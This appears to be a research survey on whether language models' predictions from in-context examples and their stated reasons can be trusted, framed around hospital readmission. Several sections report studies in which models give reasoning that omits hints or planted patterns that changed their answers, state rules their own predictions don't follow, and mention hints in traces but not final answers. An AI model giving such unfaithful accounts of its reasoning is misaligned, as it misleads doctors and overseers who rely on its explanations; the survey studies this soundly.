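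The probe is a good idea, but a model could pass it without having memorised anything. The prompt in the main experiment stated that labels start from 0 and explained what classes 0 and 1 mean. If the probe used the same prompt, a model given only examples of class 1 could reasonably answer 0 for rows that looked very different. The four excluded datasets are well-known easy ones, where such a difference would be visible. Excluding them may have removed some successes that did not depend on memorisation, including one on a table with 30 columns.

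On the 11 remaining datasets, the model did poorly. On a scale where 0 is always guessing the commonest class and 1 is the best conventional method, it scored about 0.42. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested four common explanations for this and rejected each:

- **The classes overlap.** They shifted one class away from the other until a clean gap separated them. The conventional methods then succeeded, but Claude got only about 40% of the way from guessing to full accuracy.
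- **Text hides the columns.** They added the correct answer as an extra column, among up to 60 others. Claude found and copied it almost every time.
- **Long decimals confuse the model.** Rounding to one, four or eight decimal places made no difference.
- **There are too many rows to label at once.** Asking for half or a quarter as many labels per request left the score about the same (0.41 in both cases).

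The number of columns did matter. To vary it without changing the underlying problem much, they used random projections, which make each new column a randomly weighted sum of all the original ones and keep the distances between rows roughly the same. With more columns, Claude got worse, while all eight conventional methods, three of them versions of kNN, did as well or better. With about 16 columns or more, Claude did no better than guessing the most common class on most datasets. The same happened with 20 artificial two-dimensional problems that they expanded to as many as 64 columns, although the extra columns added no information.

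These tables are an unusually pure test. A random mixture of age, blood pressure and earlier stays means nothing to a doctor either, and a hospital's records would have column names that let the model use its medical knowledge. Names have drawbacks of their own, though. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) found that changing the variable names alone could alter the size of a language model's prediction errors by as much as 82%. kNN measures distance from the values and would give the same predictions under any names. (Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, and both researchers helped develop Nexus, a model built specifically for tables, so they have an interest in general models doing badly here. Their experiments should be easy to repeat.)

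### Matching the model to 252 classifiers

Garnelo and Czarnecki then looked for a conventional classifier that made the same predictions as Claude. For the two-dimensional problems, they gave the model 60 labelled points and asked it to label a grid of 400 others. Of 252 classifiers, the closest match was a Gaussian process, a method in which nearby points influence a prediction more than distant ones. It agreed with Claude on 91.6% of the grid, and kNN with a single neighbour agreed on 91.0%. The best matches for Qwen3-235B, a large open model, were also methods based on distance.

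On the real tables, no classifier agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of predictions, and the 30 best were all within one percentage point of each other. Claude wasn't just doing kNN with added guessing, since a version of kNN that replaced some of its predictions with the most common class, more often as the number of columns increased, matched Claude only slightly better.

The gap between 91.6% and 64.8% is probably somewhat exaggerated. For the grids, they asked Claude ten times and kept its most common answer for each point, which smooths out random variation. They ran each split of the real tables only once, with the usual randomness in the model's output. Nobody knows how often two such runs would agree, and if they agree 70% of the time, then 64.8% is close to the best any classifier could do. Reporting kappa would also help, because both figures include agreement by chance.

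### Rules the model gave for its predictions

In a separate experiment on the 20 two-dimensional problems, Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude to explain itself. It saw 160 labelled points, predicted 40 more, and supplied both an explanation in words and a formula for the rule it had used. For points inside and outside a circle, a correct formula would compare each point's distance from the centre with a cut-off. The researchers drew the boundary that each formula implied and judged by eye whether the predictions and the explanation fitted the true pattern:

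| Predictions fit the pattern | Explanation fits the pattern | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

The researchers conclude that the model states rules that its own predictions don't follow. The four problems in the second row support this, because predictions that largely fit the true pattern can't also have come from a rule with a different boundary. The ten in the third row are unclear, because the rule and the predictions were both wrong, but the predictions could still have followed the rule. Faithfulness depends on whether the rule agrees with the model's predictions, but the researchers compared each of them only with the truth. They could have applied each formula they had to the 40 points and counted how often it matched the model's predictions.

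Asking for a formula may also have caused some of the mismatches. If Claude labels points by their neighbours, as the grid experiment suggests, it has no short formula to report, and "this point is close to three blue ones" would be a more faithful answer. The six good explanations also don't prove that Claude used the rules it gave, since a model can predict from nearby points and then describe the resulting shape correctly.

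### Eight retrieved neighbours

A hospital would retrieve the records of a few similar patients rather than put its whole archive in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of retrieval on 19 tables. For each query they retrieved eight neighbours, gave them to two sizes each of Gemma3 and Qwen3, and compared the answers with a version of kNN that gives closer neighbours more weight. kNN had the highest average accuracy, at 85.5%. Gemma3-27B averaged 85.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, but the other three models were 1.9 to 3.5 points behind kNN.

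Retrieval seems to remove much of the difficulty with wide tables. On an email dataset with 57 columns, kNN scored 91.3% and the two larger models scored 90.1% and 91.6%. The search compares the columns and finds the neighbours, so a model can do well by reading their eight labels. This would also explain why the models scored so close to kNN.

The models beat kNN mainly when no label had a majority of the eight neighbours' votes. In those cases, three of the four models did better than kNN, by up to 3.6 points. When one label had five, six or seven votes, kNN did better than every model, and models that overrode the majority were wrong more often than right. When all eight neighbours agreed, the models rarely chose a different label.

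Results on medical data were mixed. On a diabetes dataset, kNN was right for 74.3% of patients and Gemma3-12B for 63.9%. They disagreed on about a third of the patients, and in those cases kNN was right about twice as often as Gemma, even though the prompt named the features. On a dataset for grading brain tumours, Gemma3-27B was 86.2% accurate and kNN 84.5%.

The method of retrieval made far more difference than the choice of predictor. When Wang and colleagues compared text embeddings of the rows, rather than measuring distance column by column as in the main experiment, accuracy fell by 16 points for kNN and Gemma3-12B and by 24 for Qwen3-8B. Embeddings may handle a written patient record better than a row of numbers, but a hospital with structured data should try both retrieval methods. Choosing the eight examples to balance their labels also lowered accuracy on all 19 datasets for both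 models tested, because it replaced close neighbours with more distant ones.

These four models had to answer with a single number and no reasoning, and they are much smaller than the leading models of 2026. The results may not hold for a model that can reason about the differences between patients before answering.

### When the neighbours can explain the prediction

If a model's predictions closely match those of kNN, showing a doctor the neighbours explains the model's behaviour reasonably well. But the hospital could then use kNN itself, which would be about as accurate and much cheaper, and the neighbours would fully explain its predictions. Narnoli and Surdeanu recommend this substitution whenever relevant examples are available.

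If the model is much more accurate than kNN, it must sometimes contradict the neighbours' vote, and in those cases the neighbours don't explain its prediction. On SST-2, GPT-4o-mini and kNN disagreed on 28 of every 100 reviews, and the accuracies imply that the model was right on 24 of them. A system that displayed the ten neighbours beside each answer would therefore have shown neighbours whose vote contradicted the answer for more than a quarter of the reviews. The model may have learned something from those neighbours, but a reader couldn't tell what.

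The advantage over voting can be large. *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to predict grammatical properties of languages from related languages, nearby languages and other known properties of the same language. The model's macro F1 score was 0.909, against 0.770 for a vote among the related languages. On the harder cases the scores were 0.893 and 0.538. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because each vote used only one of the three kinds of evidence. But a random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, had all three kinds and scored only 0.731. The model may have combined the evidence better, or it may have used facts about these languages learned in training. Either possibility is a problem for anyone who wants to treat the related languages as the explanation for its predictions.

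Models that reason at length or run code could produce different results, but no study seems to have compared them with kNN on identical retrieved examples. Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude to analyse the data before predicting, but they limited each request to 60 seconds. Cai, Gao and Chen (2025), in *TabR1*, trained a language model to reason about tables in several steps and present its reasoning traces as transparent, but a readable trace can still be unfaithful, as Claude's formulas show.

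*TopBench* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 779 questions that required a prediction from a table of past cases, such as a new customer's likely medical bill. Some models answered in text alone, and others worked as agents that could use tools over several steps. Both kinds often searched for an existing record instead of predicting a new value. Ji and colleagues conclude that better predictions will require more than access to tools.

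Code would help explain the prediction even if it didn't improve it. An agent at the hospital could write a short program that finds the nearest patients and counts their outcomes, and then report the result. The doctor could inspect the program and rerun it without Patient B. The nearest patients would fully explain the program's output, so the doctor would only have to check that the agent had reported that output unchanged.

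## Tests of the reasons the model gives

A doctor can rerun a program without Patient B to see whether the prediction changes, but can't test the model's written reasons this way. If a model writes that the man with heart failure will return because he lives alone, as Patient B did, that reason may have determined the prediction or may only sound convincing. Researchers usually test this by adding something to the prompt to influence the answer, checking that the answer changed, and looking for the influence in the stated reasoning. Reasoning that omits an influence that changed the answer is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

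### Patterns planted in the examples

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always (A), while keeping each example correct. On new questions, the models shifted towards (A) and gave step-by-step reasoning that supported (A) without mentioning the pattern, as Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) recount in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*.

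Retrieved patients who all had the same outcome form a similar pattern. Following it may be reasonable, since three similar patients with the same outcome are better evidence than three answers with the same letter. But if the model predicts readmission because the retrieved patients were all readmitted, and then gives fluid balance as the reason, the doctor won't know what the prediction was based on.

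Chua and colleagues extended the test to nine influences on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when something in the prompt pointed to that answer. The table shows results for four influences that resemble retrieved examples or their rationales, before and after training with a method described below.

| Influence in the prompt | Before training | After training |
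|---|---|---|
| A copy of the question with a wrong label | 36 points | 10 points |
| A black square beside each example's right answer, then beside a wrong option | 52 points | 21 points |
| Examples of bets where good decisions always paid off, then one where they did not match | 34 points | 25 points |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67 points | 59 points |

The first row shows that the copying effect persisted even though the model reasoned before it answered and the prompt included a warning that the label might be wrong.

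Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses in which the model had followed an influence. For most of the nine influences, no response mentioned the influence. GPT-3.5 mentioned a user's suggested answer 4% of the time and a supplied argument at the same rate. The responses came from three versions of the model, so there were only about 39 for each combination of version and influence. With so few, the check could have found no mentions even if the true rate were a few percent.

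The reasoning was often good enough to mislead a reader. For a question about an oil spill, GPT-3.5's explanation was normally that spills reduce the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt was biased towards the opposite answer, its explanation was that oil breaks down and adds nutrients. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 27% of its responses to such biased prompts were logically valid arguments for the answer the prompt was biased towards.

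The training method pairs prompts that contain an influence with reasoning the model wrote when the influence was absent. Chua and colleagues trained only on prompts in which the user suggested an answer, but the other influences in the table weakened too. The trained model's reasoning still didn't mention these influences, but it omitted less of what determined the answers because the influences now had less effect on them. A hospital can't use this method for the patient cases it retrieves, because it puts them in the prompt to influence the prediction.

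### Hints and reasoning models

Reasoning models write much more before they answer, which gives them more room to mention what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added six kinds of hint to exam questions and examined the cases where the hint had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length does not indicate that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

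Young repeated the design with 12 newer or comparable models whose weights are public. Each of 498 questions appeared once without a hint and once with each hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong option. Five hints added text to the prompt and together moved 10,276 answers to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning openly depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases and sent the unclear cases to three other models.

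| Hint | Answers changed | Mentioned, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Mentioned, by phrases and three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading program expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

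Sonnet found the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used at a time explained almost none of this variation.

The two methods' results differ most for the professor, probably because the reasoning can name the professor and then present the same answer as independently reached. A phrase search counts that as a mention, while Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the opinion. The model rankings also depend on the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first with 98.9% on one method and seventh with 68.3% on the other. Young checked the methods against each other but not against human judgements.

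DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier 39%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of a mention. The higher figures are therefore poor evidence that stated reasoning has become more faithful since 2025.

Some of the rates may also be too low. The sixth hint only moved a wrong option to position A, and 186 of 5,976 answers switched to it. If random variation caused those switches, it probably caused a similar number under every other hint, and in those cases the hint had no influence for the reasoning to mention. This matters most for the first row of the table, where only 650 answers changed. Excluding 186 random switches would raise that row's rate from 35.5% to about 50%.

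By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select exactly one option, which left little room for an explanation. Either way, a doctor who saw only the answer could miss the hint.

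Unlike most of these hints, retrieved patients are meant to help the model. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the high mention rates for stolen answer keys are a poor guide to how often a model would mention Patient B.

### Feature lists in a trial on kidney injury

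Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, compared the reasons a model gave with and without examples. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, to predict acute kidney injury for 300 hospital admissions, rank the five features that mattered most, and say whether each raised or lowered the risk. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on 8,000 other admissions. XGBoost was right for 82.3% of the 300.

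Dasula and colleagues used SHAP to find the features behind each of XGBoost's predictions. SHAP gives each input feature a positive or negative contribution to the prediction. Suppose a model predicts a 15% risk of readmission for the average patient. For one man, it predicts 30% if its only input is that he has had two earlier stays, 20% if its only input is that he lives alone, and 41% if it has both inputs. The earlier stays add 15 points if they are added first and 21 if they are added second, an average of 18. Living alone adds 5 or 11 points, an average of 8. The average patient's risk and the two contributions add up to the man's predicted risk (15 + 18 + 8 = 41).

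With *n* features, SHAP takes this average over every order π in which the features could become known:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[f\big(B_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big) - f\big(B_i^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

Here *B<sub>i</sub><sup>π</sup>* is the set of features that come before feature *i*, and *f* is the model's prediction given only the features in brackets. In practice, programs sample some of the orders and fill in the missing features with values from other cases.

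The trial then compared XGBoost's five leading features with the five that Qwen listed. The Attribution Disagreement Score is 1 − τ, where Kendall's τ measures whether two rankings put pairs of features in the same order. The score runs from 0 for identical rankings to 2 for reversed ones. Suppose XGBoost's top three features are creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), age and blood pressure, in that order, and Qwen's are creatinine, blood pressure and diabetes. A feature missing from one list takes the next rank there, here fourth. The lists agree on the order of four of the six pairs of features and disagree on two, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33 and the score is 0.67.

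Qwen received each patient's record in four versions of the prompt, which differed in the aids they included. One aid was XGBoost's top five features for that patient, with their SHAP values. The other was a set of four labelled examples, two with an injury and two without. The numbers of predicted injuries below are derived from the reported accuracy and F1 scores. Of the 300 patients, 153 actually had an injury.

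| Aid in the prompt | Accuracy | Injuries predicted | Disagreement score | Same top feature as XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0 | 1.536 | 2.3% |
| SHAP features | 0.520 | 13 | 0.881 | 37.7% |
| Four examples | 0.683 | 82 | 1.395 | 1.0% |
| Both | 0.753 | 113 | 0.378 | 82.0% |

Without either aid, Qwen predicted that nobody had an injury. The examples raised accuracy by 19 points, perhaps partly by showing that "injury" was a likely answer. They weren't chosen for their similarity to the patient, so the gain is not evidence about retrieval. The features Qwen listed as its reasons remained about as far from those of XGBoost, the better model, as they were without the examples.

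The SHAP features had the opposite effect. Qwen repeated many of them and almost always gave the same direction of risk as XGBoost, but it still predicted an injury for only 13 patients. Dasula and colleagues call this "shallow adoption". This result is the trial's best evidence about faithfulness, because such a large change in the listed features should have changed more predictions if those features had determined them.

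The low disagreement score Qwen got with both aids is much less informative. XGBoost's ranking was in the prompt, so Qwen could lower the score by copying it. The score also compares Qwen's reasons with XGBoost's process rather than Qwen's own, so even a perfect score would not show that the reasons were faithful. If Qwen had relied on age alone and truthfully put age first, it would have scored badly wherever XGBoost relied on creatinine.

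The rise in accuracy from 0.683 to 0.753 has a similar problem. Five features with their directions and sizes often reveal XGBoost's prediction, which was usually right. Dasula and colleagues acknowledge this possible leak but argue that Qwen wasn't simply copying, because it matched XGBoost's top feature only 82% of the time and was less accurate than XGBoost. But the match rate was 1% before the prompt included the features, so partial copying remains a good explanation.

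They also claim that the aids are "super-additive", meaning that their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. This clearly holds for the disagreement score, which fell by 1.158 with both aids, compared with 0.796 for the separate effects added together. For accuracy, the extra gain is only 4 points, or 12 patients, which could be due to chance.

Disagreement with XGBoost can still serve as a warning. Qwen's stated confidence averaged about 0.86 without examples and 0.94 with them, regardless of whether it was right. A separate classifier that used the disagreement score, XGBoost's confidence and a few other measures distinguished Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones better than Qwen's own confidence did, with an AUC of 0.71 against 0.53. But the practical value is doubtful. With examples but no SHAP features, Qwen was right and XGBoost wrong for only nine of the 300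 patients, and a simple rule for switching between the models did not beat XGBoost alone.

Testing Qwen's reasons against its own behaviour requires SHAP values calculated for Qwen. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) calculated SHAP values for four small models predicting bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of financial licences. They asked each model whether a feature, such as a company's profit, would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared the reply with the direction of the feature's effect on the model's own predictions. Gemma-2-9B was right for 57% of features when it also had to explain its reply. Qwen 2.5 7B, the model in the kidney trial, was right for 29%, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

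The wording of the question may partly explain these failures. The prompt asked what effect a feature would have "on the classification task", so a model could have answered about companies in general rather than about its own predictions. The predictions were also poor, and none of the prompts contained examples. Repeating the analysis with and without labelled examples would show whether examples make the listed reasons truer. AlMarri and colleagues' method would need about 1,000 runs per patient for 50 features, the number in the kidney trial, which is feasible for such a small model.

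### Citing a case and using it

With retrieved patients in the prompt, a model can also cite one as its reason, as in "like Patient B". The first check is whether the model's description of that patient matches the record. In *Case Hallucinations and Steps Toward Repair*, Wilkerson and Leake asked Llama 3 70B to pick the most similar patient from a list of ten and use that case to judge how urgently a new patient needed care. In 32% of first attempts, the patient it described differed from every patient on the list, usually in one or two details such as heart rate or blood pressure. When it also had to pick a second patient, the rate for that choice was 44% or 68%, depending on the instruction.

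The model did not alter the cases when the prompt contained only one or two that a search had already selected. The problem may therefore be the long lists or the task of choosing from them. An automatic check that sent errors back to the model removed most of them, though accuracy usually fell slightly. These percentages are rough because there were only 25 test patients. A hospital could avoid the problem by printing the original record beside the model's answer.

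An accurate citation can still be unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers from memory and then cites a document that happens to agree. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the internal process that determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation. They asked each question, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a sentence that gave the answer and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured how this changed the likelihood of starting a citation relative to ending the sentence.

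Copying the state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. The early layers apparently mark a name that appears in both the document and the question, and later layers use this mark. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components involved by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, while the answers hardly changed. So the model can add a citation without changing how it produces its answer, which must be possible for a citation to be unfaithful.

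van Dort and Heuss conclude that citations rely heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. Their design may exaggerate this. In their tests, a matching name always meant that the document contained the answer, so even a careful reader could have used the name as a shortcut. A sentence about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would be a better test. They also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how often a citation and an answer came from separate processes. For the hospital, the worry is that "heart failure" and "lives alone" in both records might trigger a citation of Patient B even if B's outcome had no effect.

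Exact quotations are easier for a reader to check. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on labelling documents and quoting the passages that supported each label. The prompts contained four or six randomly chosen examples with quotations. Both models usually quoted accurately, but on one set of long scientific articles GPT-4 returned no valid quotation 40% of the time.

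Elbakian and Carton distinguish between using models' quotations to learn how they chose a label and using them to judge whether the label is right. They tested the second use by comparing the quotations with passages that people had marked. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the F1 score for overlap between GPT-4's quotations and the marked passages was 0.76 when its label was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. On a set of online comments that might contain personal attacks, the scores were 0.85 and 0.15.

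Much of that difference probably comes from the scoring. People marked no evidence in comments without an attack, so if GPT-4 wrongly identified an attack and quoted it, the overlap was automatically zero. On MultiRC, a reading test whose texts contain marked evidence, the scores were much closer, at 0.71 and 0.59. Poor evidence is still a reason to doubt an answer, but a weaker one than the SciFact figures suggest.

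Ye and Durrett had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-3 and its successors. The models' explanations could misstate the facts in the prompt or fail to support the answer, but answers were more often correct when people judged the explanation sound.

Asking for quotations also seemed to raise accuracy on the two datasets with the longest documents, but Elbakian and Carton scored only responses with a valid quotation. GPT-4's 88.8% on the scientific articles is 159 correct labels out of 179, from a sample of 300. The excluded responses may have come from the hardest articles.

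### Predicting the model from its reasons

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests explanations by how well they help a reader predict the model's behavior. Suppose a model predicts readmission for the man with heart failure, and its explanation is that nobody is at home to notice a decline. A reader should then expect a different prediction for an otherwise identical man whose daughter lives with him. If the model makes the same prediction for both men, the explanation was misleading.

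The researchers collected 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, including heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer and moral dilemmas. The cases in a pair differed in at most two features, and both came from real data, which avoids impossible patients. Each of 18 models answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, with and without the explanation. The measure, called normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

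$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

*A* is the accuracy of the five predictors. If they are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 33%.

Explanations helped predictors for every model, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The raw gains were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The tested models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are much stronger than most of the models in the other tests of stated reasoning. The result also held when the predictors received the model's reasoning trace instead of the explanation it wrote for users.

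But an explanation can be helpful without being faithful. Any sensible account of heart disease might help someone guess how a competent model will answer. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models and from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. Across the five families, models' own explanations gave an NSG 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than the replacements did.

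The advantage is consistent and statistically clear, so the explanations contain some information specific to the model that wrote them. But explanations from other models provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, even though those models can't report the original model's internal process. Most of the predictive value seems to come from reasoning that many models share. The headline figures are therefore a better measure of the explanations' usefulness than of their faithfulness.

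Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men instead of continuing into the women. The average NSG was 6% on such dilemmas and 43% on diabetes.

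Randomness in the models' answers limits the possible score but doesn't explain most of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8%, while the model's explanations scored 35.6%. The researchers caution that an average doesn't guarantee that the explanation of any particular decision is sound.

These results are compatible with the failures in the hint tests because the two methods vary different parts of the prompt. When a patient's age or cholesterol changes, an explanation that describes the role of those features helps, even if it omits another influence that stays the same. Hint tests check for such omissions. A model could correctly describe how it weighs medical facts and still fail to mention that a professor's opinion, or a row of answers marked (A), had changed its answer.

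The prompts in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also contained no past patients, so the results can't show whether a model's reasons reflect how it used them. Testing that would require keeping the man with heart failure the same and changing the retrieved patients. A reader would see the model's reasons and predict whether reversing Patient B's outcome would change its answer. If the reasons attributed the prediction to her return to hospital, but the answer stayed the same when her record was changed to show that she had stayed well, they would have misled the reader about how her record affected the prediction.

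## Tests with poorly matched examples

If the hospital's archive holds no patient like the man with heart failure, a search for the three most similar patients will still return three. Their records are genuine and their outcomes correct, unlike the swapped rationales and wrong labels in earlier experiments, but they are of little use for predicting his outcome. Few researchers have tested such cases directly. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that add other kinds of text to a prompt, such as encyclopedia passages or an irrelevant sentence in a mathematics problem.

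### Four kinds of mismatch

Two records can look similar but differ in the fact that decides the outcome. Suppose the man is going to a nursing home with staff on duty at night. His record still resembles Patient B's, with the same diagnosis and number of earlier stays, but the reason she came back doesn't apply to him.

The examples can also come from a different population. If the ward borrows records from a specialist heart clinic, those patients may be sicker in ways the records don't show. The archive can also contain the right kind of patients in the wrong proportions, which makes readmission look more or less common than it is. Finally, the archive may have no relevant case, perhaps because the new patient has a disease the ward has never treated.

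The similarity score is a useful warning mainly when no case is relevant. One sentence about a nursing home may barely change an embedding, and a close match doesn't show how many similar patients are missing from the archive.

### A case base with the wrong outcome rate

A hospital might deliberately build a balanced case base, in which half the patients were readmitted, even if the true rate on the ward is 10%, because a model can overlook readmission as an answer when none of the examples in its prompt include it. If four of a new patient's five nearest neighbours were readmitted, a naive reading would put his risk at 80%.

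The correction uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. With *π* for the true rate and *π<sub>b</sub>* for the rate in the case base,

$$\text{true odds} = \text{odds among neighbours} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_b/(1-\pi_b)}$$

Four out of five means odds of 4 to 1. In a balanced case base, the fraction's denominator is 1, so the true odds are 4 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.44, which is a probability of 0.44/1.44, or about 31%.

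Counting patients gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 came back and 900 did not. A balanced archive keeps all 100 who came back and 100 of the others, so each patient who did not come back represents nine. Four of the five neighbours came back and the fifth counts as nine who did not, which gives 4/13, or 31%. That is about three times the ward's average, but most patients like this one will not come back.

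The calculation assumes that the share among the neighbours estimates the patient's risk in the balanced case base, but five neighbours are too few to estimate it well. If three had come back instead of four, the corrected risk would be 14%. If all five had, it would be 100%, which is not credible.

It also assumes that only the proportions differ, so that readmitted patients in the archive are like those on the ward. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, call such a difference in proportions alone prevalence shift. The assumption holds if the hospital balanced its archive by dropping patients at random, but probably not if it borrowed the archive from a heart clinic.

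Only indirect evidence suggests that a language model would make the naive reading. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier research in which models favoured the most common label among their examples. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), models that saw a series of coin flips gave probabilities close to those Bayes' rule would give for the same flips. A model that treated patients like coin flips would take the archive's 50% as evidence about the ward.

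*Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) found that adding 50 examples to a clinical prompt changed the predicted risk by very different amounts for different patients. The formula corrects the share among the neighbours. Applying it to the model's predicted probability would be a guess, because that probability may already reflect the ward's lower rate.

Iqbal and colleagues measured how much a correction of this kind helps. They tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option in a list, and resampled the test data to change the proportions of the labels. Jev's prompt contained no examples. The correction estimated the new proportions from Jev's predictions, without new labels. It lowered calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech. It had no clear effect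 on three other datasets.

On hate speech, Jev's calibration error was about 28 points even before the proportions changed, so the wrong rate caused only a small part of the error. Recalibrating with labelled data helped far more than correcting the rate. A hospital has such data because it learns after 30 days which patients had returned.

Knowing the true rate doesn't remove all calibration error either. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) predicted whether AI agents would fail at their tasks, then corrected the predictions using each agent's actual failure rate. The overall calibration gap fell from 0.106 to 0.042, but two of the agents still had gaps of more than 0.10. Those two presumably differed from the others in more than how often they failed.

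### A true or false setting in the prompt

A prompt with no examples can also suggest the wrong outcome rate. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 322 quiz cases from a radiology journal. The model read each patient's history and a description of the images, then listed its most likely diagnosis and two alternatives.

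One prompt described no setting. Another correctly told the model that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases are more likely than typical presentations of common ones. A third falsely described a patient visiting a primary care clinic.

| Setting in the prompt | Right diagnosis among the three | Right diagnosis listed first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 57.8% |
| Quiz (true) | 70.2% | 60.2% |
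| Primary care (false) | 59.9% | 52.8% |

In one case, the patient had a rare infection, actinomycosis, linked to a contraceptive device in the womb. Claude named the infection when it was told about the quiz. When it was given no setting or the false one, it listed pelvic inflammatory disease, diverticulitis and colorectal cancer, which are all much more common.

The false setting clearly lowered accuracy on both measures. The true setting helped mainly with the alternatives. It improved the first diagnosis in only eight more cases, which could be due to chance. Fukushima and colleagues suggest the model may reason in a roughly Bayesian way. The direction of the changes fits that, but the researchers had no correct probabilities to compare with the model's, so they couldn't test whether it adjusted by the right amount.

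The prompts also differed in more than the setting. The quiz prompt gave the model the goal of answering correctly, and the clinic prompt gave it the role of a primary care physician. Fukushima and colleagues compare the false setting to poisoned training data, but a simpler explanation is that the clinic prompt led the model to favor common diseases. That is sensible in a clinic, where the same prompt might well have raised accuracy.

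### Earlier cases that only look relevant

In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing cases with a different deciding fact. They used invented credit card applications and rules modelled on legal precedent, under which an earlier case is relevant only if every fact in it also holds for the new applicant.

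Suppose a bank once approved someone with a low income and a short credit history because they had a long, stable job. A new applicant also has a short credit history and has a good relationship with the bank, but has not held a job for long. The two applications look alike, but the earlier approval is not a precedent for this applicant.

Each new application came with ten earlier cases written in prose, chosen at random instead of by similarity. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, both small or old models by 2026, judged whether each case was relevant, and both leaned towards calling the cases relevant.

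Fungwacharakorn and colleagues propose a method in which the model checks each case separately, and a program then applies the rules to the cases that pass. They compared this with putting all ten cases and the rules into one prompt. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over the two possible default outcomes (the default is the answer that applies when no earlier case is relevant).

| Facts in the new application | Earlier cases that are relevant | All cases in one prompt | Separate check of each case |
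|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 6% | 59% | 35% |
| 7 | about 12% | 65% | 45% |
| 8 | about 25% | 50% | 70% |
| 9 | about 50% | 26% | 84% |
| 10 | 100% | 36% | 97% |

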